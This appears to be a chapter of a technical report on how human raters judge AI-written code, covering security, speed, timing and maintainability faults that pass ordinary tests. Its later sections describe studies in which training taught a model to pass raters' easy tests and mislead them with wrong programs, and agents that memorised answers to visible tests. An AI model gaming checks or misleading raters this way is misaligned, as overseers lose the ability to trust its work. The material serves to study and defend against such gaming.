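The methods so far mostly compare a program's output with the right answer for some input, and the fault classes in the older experiments mostly describe ways of getting a wrong result. But a program can return the right result every time a rater runs it and still let an attacker in, become very slow on real data, fail when two people use it at once, or be too badly written to maintain. If the rater and the model have both misread the request, the program can also pass every test while doing the wrong job.

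### A folder check that passes ordinary tests

McAleese and colleagues give a short example of a security fault. The request is for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the folder `/safedir`. In simplified form, ChatGPT's answer was:

```python
def get_file_object(path):
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
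        raise FileAccessError("Access not allowed.")
    try:
        return open(full_path, "r")
    except FileNotFoundError:
        print("File not found.")
```

Here `abspath` writes the path out in full and resolves any `..`, which means "go up one folder". The next line checks whether the result starts with the text `/safedir`.

| Path | Correct response | What the function does |
|---|---|---|
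| `/safedir/report.txt` | open | opens |
| `/etc/passwd` | refuse | refuses |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | refuse | refuses |
| `/safedir_other/plan.txt` | refuse | opens |
| `/safedir/link`, which links to `/etc/passwd` | refuse | opens |

A careful rater might try the first three paths and approve the program, especially since the third is a well-known way to escape from a folder. The fourth path gets through because `startswith` compares characters, and the neighbouring folder's name begins with the same eight. The last path gets through because `abspath` doesn't check whether a file is a link to somewhere else.

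Someone reading the code can find such faults by stating what each check compares, then looking for an input that passes the check but breaks the rule in the request. Here the code checks that the path's text starts with `/safedir`, but the rule is that the file must be inside that folder. A tester can find the same fault by trying the forbidden path that looks most like an allowed one, a kind of boundary value.

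The rater also has to create the neighbouring folder and put a file in it. Otherwise the function prints "File not found.", which is easy to mistake for a refusal. The example call at the end of ChatGPT's full answer is even less informative, because if the example file doesn't exist, the program prints "File not found." and then "File accessed successfully."

OpenAI's critic model, which writes reviews of code, pointed out both holes. It suggested `commonpath`, a function that compares whole folder names, or a more robust method. The call it wrote would stop the fourth path but not the fifth, because it still used the result of `abspath`. Replacing `abspath` with `realpath`, which follows links, would stop both. A rater who accepts a suggested repair should therefore run both tests again.

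Passing ordinary tests is weak evidence that a program is secure. A program that fails on one path in a million will seem nearly perfect in ordinary use, but an attacker will look for the path that fails. Even one test that imitates an attacker could help more than many additional ordinary tests.

Some security faults don't affect a program's output. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) reports that AI-written build files, which tell a computer how to assemble a program, sometimes contain passwords or insecure web addresses. Such a file can work normally every time. A static analyser, a tool that searches code for known dangerous patterns without running it, can often find these faults, but someone has to act on its warnings. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had accepted some AI-written changes that triggered new security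 warnings, with no visible discussion of the warnings.

### What experienced reviewers missed

The reviewers in the experiment by McAleese and colleagues were contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%. They spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review but caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than either the critic model or an ordinary version of ChatGPT. The paper charts the human catch rate but doesn't state the number.

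McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that the contractors made fewer comments per review than the models. They add that the contractors sometimes didn't know a particular library and that some of the bugs were hard to find.

The first explanation matters less for a rater who only accepts or rejects a program. A bug counted as caught only if the written review mentioned it, so a contractor who reported one serious problem and stopped got no credit for the others. Models that wrote longer reviews caught more bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. Contractors working alone reported far fewer nonexistent bugs than the models did, which would help prevent false rejections.

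The bugs were also deliberately subtle. Other contractors had inserted them into model-written answers and were asked to check that a critic model missed each one in at least one of three attempts. People found it easier to write a complete review of code whose faults a rater had spotted during normal work, but that set favored easy faults because it included only ones someone had already caught. We can't use either set to estimate how many ordinary faults the contractors would miss.

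The experiment had no comparison group of contractors who couldn't run the code. In a separate experiment, contractors from the same pool had twenty minutes to choose the correct program from a pair without running either one. They did worse as the problems got harder, but these were competition problems, so the results can't replace the missing comparison group.

Later work at OpenAI leaves the same question open for model reviewers. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) gave a GPT-5 reviewer access to the whole code base and the ability to run code. The reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. It was given both kinds of access at once, so the improvement could have come from either.

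A second rater may not catch what the first one missed. McAleese and colleagues had a critic model look for problems in ChatGPT answers that a contractor had called flawless. When the critic claimed to find one, a contractor who was shown the criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without criticism, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Most of the answers weren't code, and the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the first covers only answers that the critic had flagged. The figures still suggest that raters tend to miss the same problems.

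### How well developers judge correctness, speed and security

The experiment by Liu and colleagues gives the clearest comparison of how well people judge different qualities. One program in each pair was always better, but a tie still earned half a point:

score = share right + ½ × share tied.

Readers can calculate from the published scores, and the portion of those scores that came from ties, how often the developers were wrong and how often they failed to choose.

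| Quality | Right | Tied | Wrong | Score | Right when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% | 78% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% | 87% |

The efficiency and security scores are low for different reasons. When judging efficiency, the developers picked the slower program in about a fifth of pairs. When judging security, they rarely picked the less secure program but usually saw no difference, yet they reported high or very high confidence in all their security judgements. So a rating team shouldn't treat a general programmer's verdict of "equally secure" as evidence that both programs are safe.

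Language models had the opposite pattern. Among the models compared, all from 2024, the highest security score was 99.5%, but the highest correctness score, from a different model, was only 68.9%. The security score probably overstates the models' ability, because Liu and colleagues used static analysers to decide which program was secure, so the faults followed recognisable patterns. A fault specific to one program's purpose could be much harder for a model to find.

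### Programs that slow down

A program in Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, calculates Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two. In simplified form:

```python
def fibonacci(n):
    if n < 0:
        print("Incorrect input")
    elif n == 1:
        return 0
    elif n == 2:
        return 1
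    else:
        return fibonacci(n - 1) + fibonacci(n - 2)
```

The program gives the right answer for the tenth number almost instantly. But each call makes two more, and the program keeps recalculating numbers it has already found. The last column is based on an assumed speed of ten million calls a second.

| *n* | Number of calls | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 109 | instant |
| 30 | 1.7 million | 0.2 seconds |
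| 40 | 205 million | 20 seconds |
| 50 | 25 billion | 42 minutes |

A rater who stops at 30 would probably approve the program. Someone reading it could notice that the function calls itself twice, and someone running it could time a few increasing values of *n* and see that the time grows much faster than *n*. (The program also crashes when *n* is 0, which an ordinary boundary test would reveal.)

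The slowdown is usually less dramatic. A common cause is a loop that searches a whole list on every pass, and in Python the search can be as inconspicuous as `if x in names`. If the time is roughly proportional to *n*ᵏ, where *n* is the size of the input, then doubling the input shows the value of *k*:

*k* ≈ log₂(time for 2*n* ÷ time for *n*).

If doubling the input doubles a program's running time, the time grows in proportion to input size (*k* = 1), and the program will usually cope with more data. If doubling the input quadruples the running time, the time grows with the square of input size (*k* = 2), so an input a hundred times larger would take ten thousand times longer. The inputs must be large enough that the program's start-up time doesn't matter.

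Whether slowness on large inputs is a fault depends on how much data the person who asked for the program has, which is often missing from the request. Comparing two programs by running time can also be unfair, because other work on the same machine can slow one of them. Liu and colleagues avoided this by counting processor instructions instead of measuring time.

### Faults that depend on timing

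Some programs fail only when two things happen at nearly the same moment. Suppose a website uses this function to book a room:

```python
def book(room, name):
    if room not in bookings:
        bookings[room] = name
        return "Booked"
    return "Taken"
```

If a rater uses a model-written function to book a room and then tries to book it again, the function correctly returns "Booked" and then "Taken". But if two people send requests at once, the function can check that the room is free for both before it saves either booking. Both people then see "Booked", and the second booking overwrites the first.

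If two overlapping requests both succeed when only one should, and this happens in one of every thousand runs with overlapping requests, a rater would need about 4,600 such runs to have a 99% chance of seeing it. A much quicker test is to add a short pause after the check and send two requests together, then confirm that exactly one succeeds. A rater reading the code can look for a check followed by an action and consider what might change in between. The file-access function has the same weakness, since someone could replace a permitted file with a link after the function checks the file but before it opens it.

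Other interactions involve code that the rater never sees. A function may work by itself but break another part of the program that relied on its old behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues say that reviewers who see only a proposed change often miss how it interacts with the rest of the code. A rater who sees only one function has the same problem, and testing that function more thoroughly won't solve it.

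Experienced reviewers seem to recognise that passing tests is weak evidence that code is correct when it handles simultaneous events, security or complex features. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers whether, once a change had passed a project's automatic checks, they would accept it without asking for an explanation. Few were willing to do so for such code, even when a person had written it, and they were less willing still when AI had written it. The answers describe the reviewers' attitudes and do not measure how many faults they would catch.

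### Patches that pass tests but that maintainers reject

Maintainers, the people responsible for a shared program, have to maintain the code they accept, so they judge more than its output. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an AI evaluation organisation, asked four maintainers from three open-source Python projects to review 296 AI-written changes. Of these, 265 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in such projects. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written each change.

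The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and said they would accept only 68% of them. To allow for inconsistency between reviewers, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would have an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests would not have been accepted. Across the five models, the average score from maintainers was 24 percentage points lower than the score from the automatic tests.

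The maintainers' main reasons fell into three groups. Some changes didn't solve the reported problem, some broke other code, and some were poorly written or ignored the project's standards. The first group matters most to a rater who cares only about correctness, because these programs passed every test but, in the maintainer's judgement, still didn't do their job.

METR also counted how many changes the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, in case they were rejecting good code over trivial details. About 85% of the human-written changes met this lower standard, but the models' scores on it were still roughly half their test scores.

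The maintainers knew the changes had passed tests but couldn't use their projects' automatic checks during the review, so their objections probably came mainly from reading the changes and knowing the project. The models couldn't revise their work after feedback, as human contributors normally can. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share of rejected changes may be different for current models.

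METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, gives examples of these problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and METR's staff reviewed 15 of the results. Four had passed the tests written by the projects' developers, but the staff judged that none of the four was ready to use. One had a fault in its main function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. Both projects have unusually high standards, and a short script for personal use wouldn't need all of this work.

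One function from that study has a flaw that never affects its output. It counts the characters in a text by adding one to the number of breaks between them, then checks whether the count is zero. The count can never be zero, so the lines that handle this case never run, and the next programmer has to work out why they are there. A reader can spot these unreachable lines, and a coverage tool would show that no test had reached them.

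Decisions to accept or reject changes in live projects are harder to interpret than METR's experiment. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected AI-written fixes and found that 17.3% had been inactive for a long time and 5.9% had been replaced by another change. Most rejected security changes in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) had likewise received no feedback or become inactive. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) looked at AI-written changes that nobody had discussed and found that accepted and rejected ones had similar effects on complexity, code quality and security warnings. A reward model trained on these decisions would therefore learn a good deal besides code quality.

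Programmers also disagree about what makes code easy to maintain. Mokhova and colleagues had 73 experts compare about 3,000 pairs of programs that differed in readability, comments, complexity or division into functions. In the paper's Fibonacci example, one expert strongly preferred the version with many comments and two preferred the one with few. A written standard would help raters judge consistently, but it can't establish which version is better for every project.

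### A misread request

Suppose someone asks on 7 October for a program that reports "last month's sales". The model might add up the sales for September or for the previous 30 days. Both totals look plausible, and a rater who reads the request the same way as the model will write tests that the program passes.

To find out which meaning the program uses, the rater can enter a sale of 100 on 2 September and a sale of 1 on 3 October. A total of 100 means the program uses the calendar month, and a total of 1 means it uses the last 30 days. The rater has to notice the ambiguity first, so it helps to write down what each phrase in the request could mean before seeing the program. Running the program doesn't show which meaning is right, because only the person who made the request knows that.

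The file-access request is also ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether the function should open files for reading, writing or both. ChatGPT's version only reads. The critic model listed this as a problem, but McAleese and colleagues thought it overstated the severity. If the rater can't ask what was meant, it is better to record the ambiguity than to reject the program for following a reasonable interpretation.

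### Choosing a check for each quality

A rater with ten minutes can't make every check in the table below, so they should choose which to do first based on the program's likely use. For example, security matters more for a function that handles strangers' files than for a script that one person will run once.

| Quality | Reading | Running | Special tool | Specialist or other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
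| Security | Compare what each check tests with what the request forbids | Try the forbidden input most like an allowed one | Static analyser, for known patterns | Security specialist, if the program handles passwords or strangers' input |
| Speed on large inputs | Look for repeated searches and functions that call themselves more than once | Time the program as the input doubles | Profiler, which shows where the time goes | Someone who knows how much data the program will handle |
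| Rare interactions | Look for a gap between a check and the action that relies on it | Add a pause and make two requests overlap | Stress-testing tool, which repeats many overlapping requests | Developer who knows the connected code |
| Maintainability | Usually the best method | Little help | Style checker and coverage tool | Maintainer of the project |
| Fit with the request | List possible meanings before seeing the program | Try an input on which the meanings give different results | A model can suggest meanings the rater missed | The person who made the request |

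## Programs trained to pass the checks that raters make

Most of the faults described so far get past raters by chance. Training can make this systematic, because a wrong program that passes the raters' usual checks gets the same reward as a correct one. In the most direct experiment on this, Wen and colleagues trained a model to pass the kind of tests that raters write, then asked people to judge its programs.

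### A reward based on raters' habits

The researchers started with DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small code-writing model, and trained it to imitate sample solutions to 2,148 APPS problems. They didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, the usual next step, so they ran a pilot study to see how their raters worked. The raters often relied on tests they wrote themselves, an average of 2.4 per program, and kept the inputs simple, avoiding things like large integers.

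Wen and colleagues based a proxy reward on this habit. A program scored 1 if it passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were those that the most programs from the starting model passed. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems to raise this score.

The proxy imitated the raters fairly well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another. Actual correctness correlated less with the verdicts, at 0.49. A model trained on this proxy was therefore learning to satisfy something closer to the raters' opinion than to actual correctness.

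### The raters and their pay

Twenty people judged ten practice programs each. The researchers dropped those who seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's answers and those who carelessly rejected a program after giving it input in the wrong format, which left ten raters. The interface also blocked copying to stop raters from pasting programs into ChatGPT.

The main experiment used 250 problems, each with one program from the starting model and one from the trained model. Raters didn't know which model had written a program, and nobody saw the same problem twice. Their pay depended on the verdict and on how confident they said they were:

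| Stated confidence in the verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

A rater whose verdict is right with probability *p* earns an average of 1 + 8*p* dollars by stating full confidence and 2 + 2*p* dollars by stating 75%. Full confidence pays more whenever *p* is above one sixth. Even a rater who tossed a coin would average $5 by stating full confidence, compared with $3 at 75% and $2 for admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the stated confidence levels aren't true probabilities.

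Pay can't have been the raters' only motive, because after training they mostly approved the additional wrong programs at 75% confidence. Still, the payment scheme gave raters a reason to guess when they had found nothing wrong but weren't convinced the program was correct. It also treated wrong approvals and wrong rejections the same, so raters had no financial reason to be more careful about approving a program than about rejecting one.

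### More approval, but hardly more correct programs

After training, raters approved 14.3 percentage points more programs, although the share of correct programs barely changed.

| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' error rate | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The false positive rate covers only problems on which both models' programs were wrong, so a difference in the problems can't explain the increase.

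The raters' error rate rose by 14.4 points, almost exactly as much as their approval rate. Each additional wrong program they approve adds one error and one approval, while each additional correct program they reject adds an error but removes an approval. If training left correctness unchanged, the two increases could match this closely only if it led raters to approve more wrong programs but reject almost no additional correct ones.

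Nine of the ten raters made more mistakes on the trained model's programs. A test comparing each rater's error rate on the two models gave *p* = 0.049, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. If the average rater's increase was close to the overall 14.4 points, that *p*-value corresponds to a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to almost 29 points. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that raters did worse, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

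The raters don't seem to have tried less hard on the trained model's programs. They spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests, which also differed more from each other. These measures have weaknesses, though. The raters already used nine of their ten minutes on the starting model's programs, so the time could hardly have risen. The researchers measured how much the tests differed by edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to change to turn one test into another. A long list and a short list can differ greatly by that measure even if the program handles them in the same way.

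Because every rater could run code, the experiment can't show whether people who only read it would have been misled more often or less often. They wouldn't have been reassured by passing tests, but the trained model's code was harder to read.

### How the raters' tests lost their value

One example problem from Wen and colleagues concerns a queue at a cinema. Each person holds a 25, 50 or 100 ruble bill, a ticket costs 25 rubles, and the clerk starts with no money. The program must determine whether the clerk can serve everyone in order and give the right change.

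The starting model's program checked the bills of the previous two people in the queue. Raters easily saw that this makes no sense for the first person, who has nobody in front. They expected the program to crash, though in Python it would usually look at the end of the queue instead, which is also wrong. The trained model's program was wrong too, but no line in it looked as suspicious, and it passed all five tests that the rater wrote.

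A shorter invented program shows how a wrong answer to this problem can pass many simple tests:

```python
def can_sell(bills):
    till = 0
    for bill in bills:
        change = bill - 25
        if change > till:
            return "NO"
        till += 25
    return "YES"
```

| Queue | Right answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| `[25]` | YES | YES |
| `[50]` | NO | NO |
| `[25, 50]` | YES | YES |
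| `[25, 100]` | NO | NO |
| `[25, 25, 50, 100]` | YES | YES |
| `[25, 50, 50]` | NO | YES |

The program keeps track of how much money the clerk has but not of which bills. In the last queue, the clerk gives the only 25 to the second person and has just a 50 when the third person needs change. Of the 39 possible queues of up to three people, only this one exposes the fault. Longer queues expose it more often, and the program gives a wrong answer for 19 of the 243 possible queues of five people. If the reward depended on passing two easy tests, this program would very probably receive the full reward.

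A reader could find the fault in this version by asking what `till` stands for. Training made that kind of reading harder. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions, small named pieces that a reader can check one at a time. They also had higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through the code. Wen and colleagues argue that raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on testing, and that the model had learned to pass the simple tests the raters wrote.

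In one example, the starting model's program passed 58.1% of the reference suite, but a rater did not approve it because its clear structure made it easy to see that it missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%. The rater couldn't follow its tangled logic, but approved it after it passed all three tests the rater wrote.

In another example, a program passed all four of a rater's tests and convinced the rater that it was certainly correct, but passed only 26.8% of the reference suite. Four tests drawn at random from that suite would all pass about 0.5% of the time (0.268⁴), so the rater's tests were clearly much easier than the suite as a whole. This doesn't prove that the model had learned to predict the rater's tests, because a program that handles only simple inputs will pass simple tests however it was produced. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations,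 so the examples don't show how often such extreme cases occur. Their broader and more informative observation is that the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the rater's first test, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of the rater's tests.

Training can have this effect without teaching the model any new mistakes. Suppose the model can't solve certain problems, so every program it writes for them is wrong. A quarter of these programs each fail 5% of simple tests, and the rest each fail 60%. About 35% of the programs pass two simple tests. If training shifts the model's output to match the mix among the programs that passed, 65% of its programs now come from the group that rarely fails, and 64% pass two new simple tests. Another round of training raises this to 84%. Every program is still wrong and the raters test in the same way, but they now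 catch 16% of the programs instead of 65%.

### Training on the full suite

Wen and colleagues also trained a model with a reward given only to programs that passed every test in the full reference suite. Raters judged its programs on 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness improved, while approval and the false positive rate rose much less than with the two-test reward. The raters also became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better.

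This comparison suggests that the problem came from the two easy tests rather than from reinforcement learning in general. It doesn't offer a general remedy, though, because raters matter most where no full test suite exists.

### Was the experiment realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and concluded that flaws in the training had probably inflated its results. Their strongest evidence concerns the other half of the study, in which a model answered questions about stories. The training software cut the stories so short that, in more than 85% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. Training under these conditions can teach a model to sound convincing but is unlikely to teach it to answer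 correctly.

The programming half had a milder version of the problem. The software limited each problem description to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), and about 30% of the descriptions were longer, though Chandna and colleagues give the figure as 35% in their summary. The model's programs also had to fit within 384 tokens, which could have encouraged it to write dense code that is harder to read. A model that sees only part of a description might also add code for cases it has to guess at.

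Chandna and colleagues then reran part of the question-answering experiment with a newer model and complete stories, and had the model reason before answering. Reward had risen while accuracy slipped in the original, but both rose in the rerun, with accuracy reaching over 70%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the original pattern didn't return. The missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the choice of model or the new instructions must have mattered too. The rerun didn't cover programming and had no human raters.

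The original researchers replied that they had used a flawed reward on purpose, to study what happens when supervision is flawed. They hadn't told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may still have this problem. In the programming half, they meant the flawed reward to imitate raters who have little time to write tests.

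The reply is convincing about their intentions, but it is hard to reconcile with the original paper's claim that the behaviour "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". Hiding part of the description in almost a third of problems isn't innocuous, and the paper doesn't mention it.

Even so, the critique applies less strongly to the programming result. The two-test reward came from running the programs, so it carried some information about correctness, unlike scores from a reward model that hasn't seen the story. If the same length limits applied in the full-suite comparison, which the paper doesn't state, they can't by themselves explain why the two-test model misled raters so much more. They could still have made the effect larger, particularly by encouraging dense code. The critics have said they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the programming result.

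The 18-point rise in false positives is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to exploit raters' habits when it is trained against them. But it is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a developer's real training, which would use a different reward and a much more capable model.

### What later studies add

No known study from 2025 or 2026 repeats the programming experiment with human raters. Zhuo and colleagues collected votes from people who had run the code, but they didn't compare a model before and after training. Kaufman and Murali found that programmers often accept incorrect properties written by a model, but nobody had trained that model to get its properties accepted.

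The closest follow-up study used no human raters. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 short Python exercises. One version was rewarded for passing each exercise's original tests (about three), and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests. Everything else was the same, and Zhang registered the main predictions in advance.

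The short test suites rewarded some wrong programs. Zhang checked all 2,821 cases in which the main model earned a reward from the original tests but failed the larger set, and confirmed that about 48% involved real mistakes. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set didn't grow over 400 training steps. On new exercises, the model trained on the larger set finished only 0.2 percentage points ahead, and Zhang could rule out a gap much above 0.75 points. Models without this training also produced the wrong answers that earned rewards, which suggests that the training was rewarding existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones.

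Zhang's result is a reason not to assume that weak tests always corrupt a model. It doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues, whose model also wrote about as many correct programs after training as before. The rate at which people approved that model's incorrect programs did change, but Zhang had no human raters and couldn't measure this. Zhang also used easier exercises and smaller models, and the three original tests weren't chosen for being easy. With harder problems or longer training, the share of rewarded mistakes might have grown.

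### Making the tests harder to anticipate

A fixed test that accepts a particular wrong program will accept it every time. Zhang contrasts this with random errors in the reward, which tend to average out over training. In an earlier experiment that Zhang cites, random errors in up to 15% of rewards did little harm. Developers can reduce a wrong program's advantage by changing the tests between attempts.

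The program that passed 26.8% of its reference suite would earn the reward used by Wen and colleagues every time if it passed the two easiest tests. If the two tests were drawn at random from the suite, it would earn the reward about 7% of the time. Random draws are much less effective against a program that passes 95% of the suite, which would still earn the reward about 90% of the time, so catching rare faults requires tests designed to find them.

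Human raters can vary their tests. Suppose there are ten kinds of input worth trying, such as an empty list, repeated values or an unusual order. If every rater tries the same two kinds, a program can pass by handling only those two. If each rater gets two kinds at random, a program that handles only two has a 1 in 45 chance of passing. A program that handles nine of the ten still passes 80% of the time, so it also makes sense to have several raters test the same program with different kinds of input.

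Raters should also combine features they would normally test one at a time. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, but hidden tests used several features together. A hidden test for a database, for example, might join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups in a single query. The specification already required these combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets of tests.

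Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues measured the difference as

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Where the reference solution was under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between visible and hidden test pass rates was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points, so a program could pass every visible test and no hidden ones. Program length explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some short tasks also had large gaps. In one extreme case, an agent told to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines of code that mostly looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

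These agents had the visible tests, but the model in the rater experiment never saw the raters' tests, so the gaps aren't directly comparable. The advice to combine features still applies to small programs. For example, the invented cinema program gives correct change when one person in the queue needs it, but goes wrong when a second person needs the same kind of change.

### Keeping some tests hidden

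To check whether a rise in approval reflects better programs, the developer can run programs the model wrote before and after training on hidden tests, which neither the raters nor the training process has used. If approval and the hidden pass rate both rise, the model has probably improved. If only approval rises, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model has probably become better at getting raters to approve incorrect programs.

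A failed hidden test doesn't show why the program is wrong. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing the visible tests but failing the hidden ones doesn't prove that a model exploited the tests, since an honest attempt can also miss a case. The hidden tests may also be at fault. In the exercises Zhang studied, only about half of the disagreements came from confirmed mistakes in the programs. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programs that exploit their tests, no exploit passed all the tests on the unambiguous problems, so the paper suggests using hidden tests as a first filter before a closer look. A rating team mainly needs to know whether a program is wrong, and can wait to ask why until it decides what to change in the training.

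Developers can also look for weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted the exercises on which training would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A rating team could similarly collect the tests that raters write in a pilot and run them on programs known to be wrong. Where most of these programs pass, the raters need better tests before anyone trains a model on their verdicts.

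A hidden test suite loses its value if developers keep using it to choose between training runs, since they then select for programs that pass it. They should reserve at least some of the tests for a final check.

### Rewarding code that raters can follow

If unreadable code pushes raters towards weak tests, rewarding readable code should help them notice more faults. The best evidence comes from mathematics. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), researchers trained a model to write correct solutions that a smaller model could check. Over successive rounds, human contractors working under a time limit judged the solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the solutions were about as easy to judge as the untrained model's and were correct much more often. The paper still describes a trade-off between the best performance and ease of checking.

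*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to reduce that loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. The rewritten solutions seemed easier to follow, and accuracy didn't suffer, but the paper leaves tests with human readers to future work. If developers used this approach for code, raters would need to judge the rewritten program itself, because the rewriting could remove or add a fault.

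Nobody seems to have tested whether this kind of training helps people judge programs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve model-written code, found no well-documented study that used a reward model trained on readability as the reward and then measured the result independently. It also reports that when a system called REAL rewarded code quality alone, the model produced empty programs or comments, which scored well because they contained nothing to criticise.

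A developer can prevent this by choosing how to combine the two scores. Suppose correctness *c* is 1 or 0 and readability *r* lies between 0 and 1. If the reward is *c* + *r*, an empty file with perfect readability gets the same reward as a correct program that nobody can read. If the reward is *c* × (1 + *r*), a program that fails the tests gets no reward, and readability only affects the ranking of programs that pass. This still depends on good tests, because a readable but wrong program that passes them would get a higher reward than a correct but messy one.

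The readability score also has to reflect how well people can check the code, not just how tidy it looks. In the experiment with pairs of letters, one participant chose a faulty program partly because of a comment about alphabetical ties that didn't match what the code did. A model trained to please readers could learn to write more comments like that. One safeguard is to test whether a style helps people judge code, by giving them programs with known faults and counting how many faults they find in a fixed time. A style that raises their approval but not this number may be making the problem worse.

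## Setting the rating procedure and measuring whether running code helps

To find out whether a Run button or a set of proposed tests helps raters, a developer needs to compare how often raters are wrong with and without it. In addition to the verdicts, this requires some programs whose correctness someone has established independently and a record of how each rater reached a verdict.

### Choosing and training raters

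Wen and colleagues screened candidates with ten practice programs. That is enough to reject most people who guess, but too few to rank the rest. If the pass mark is seven out of ten, someone who guesses passes 17% of the time, and someone who is right about 80% of programs fails 12% of the time. The team should therefore read each candidate's tests and reasons as well as count correct answers.

The practice set should include correct programs, or a candidate can pass by rejecting everything. Some of the incorrect programs should run without errors on ordinary inputs, to catch candidates who only look for error messages. After each verdict, the team can show the candidate an input that exposes the fault. Raters will still have questions once the real work begins. McAleese and colleagues kept a group chat open for them.

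### Time limits and pay

A short function and a program of several hundred lines need different time limits. A pilot without a limit would show how long raters take at each level of difficulty, and the team could then set each limit at the time within which nine in ten raters finish. The team should also record when a rater runs out of time, since a verdict from the last few seconds may be a guess.

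Raters need an "unsure" option that doesn't cost them money. The pay scheme in the study by Wen and colleagues failed here, because even a coin-tosser earned more by claiming certainty. A proper scoring rule avoids this problem, since people earn most on average by reporting their real confidence. One such rule pays

8 × (1 − (1 − *r*)²) dollars,

where *r* is the probability that the rater gave to the right answer.

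| Stated confidence in the verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8.00 | $0.00 |
| 75% | $7.50 | $3.50 |
| Unsure | $6.00 | $6.00 |

With these three options, "unsure" pays best for a rater whose chance of being right is below 62.5%, and full confidence pays best above 87.5%. But a rater who does no work can answer "unsure" every time and collect six dollars, so the team should pay for that answer only when the rater also submits a reason and some saved tests.

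The rule also works only for programs whose correctness the team knows. For other programs, a flat fee based on difficulty is safer than a bonus for agreeing with other raters. Such a bonus would reward raters for guessing the popular verdict, and a rater who found an unusual fault would lose money by reporting it.

### What to save with each verdict

McAleese and colleagues required written reasons so that they could check the quality of the ratings. The team should save each reason along with the rater's confidence, the time taken, the environment version, and every test with its input, expected output and actual output. The interface can have raters enter the expected output before it shows the actual output, so that they don't just copy it.

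The room-booking program from earlier shows why the tests matter. It returns too many rooms when one booking ends as another starts and the later one comes first in the list. Suppose four raters judge it:

| Verdict | Saved test | Expected | Actual | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | none | – | – | The rater ran the program and saw no error |
| Approve | `[(9, 10), (10, 11)]` | 1 | 1 | The rater tried touching bookings, but only in time order |
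| Reject | `[(9, 10), (10, 11)]` | 2 | 1 | The rater thought touching bookings need two rooms |
| Reject | `[(10, 11), (9, 10)]` | 1 | 2 | The rater found the fault |

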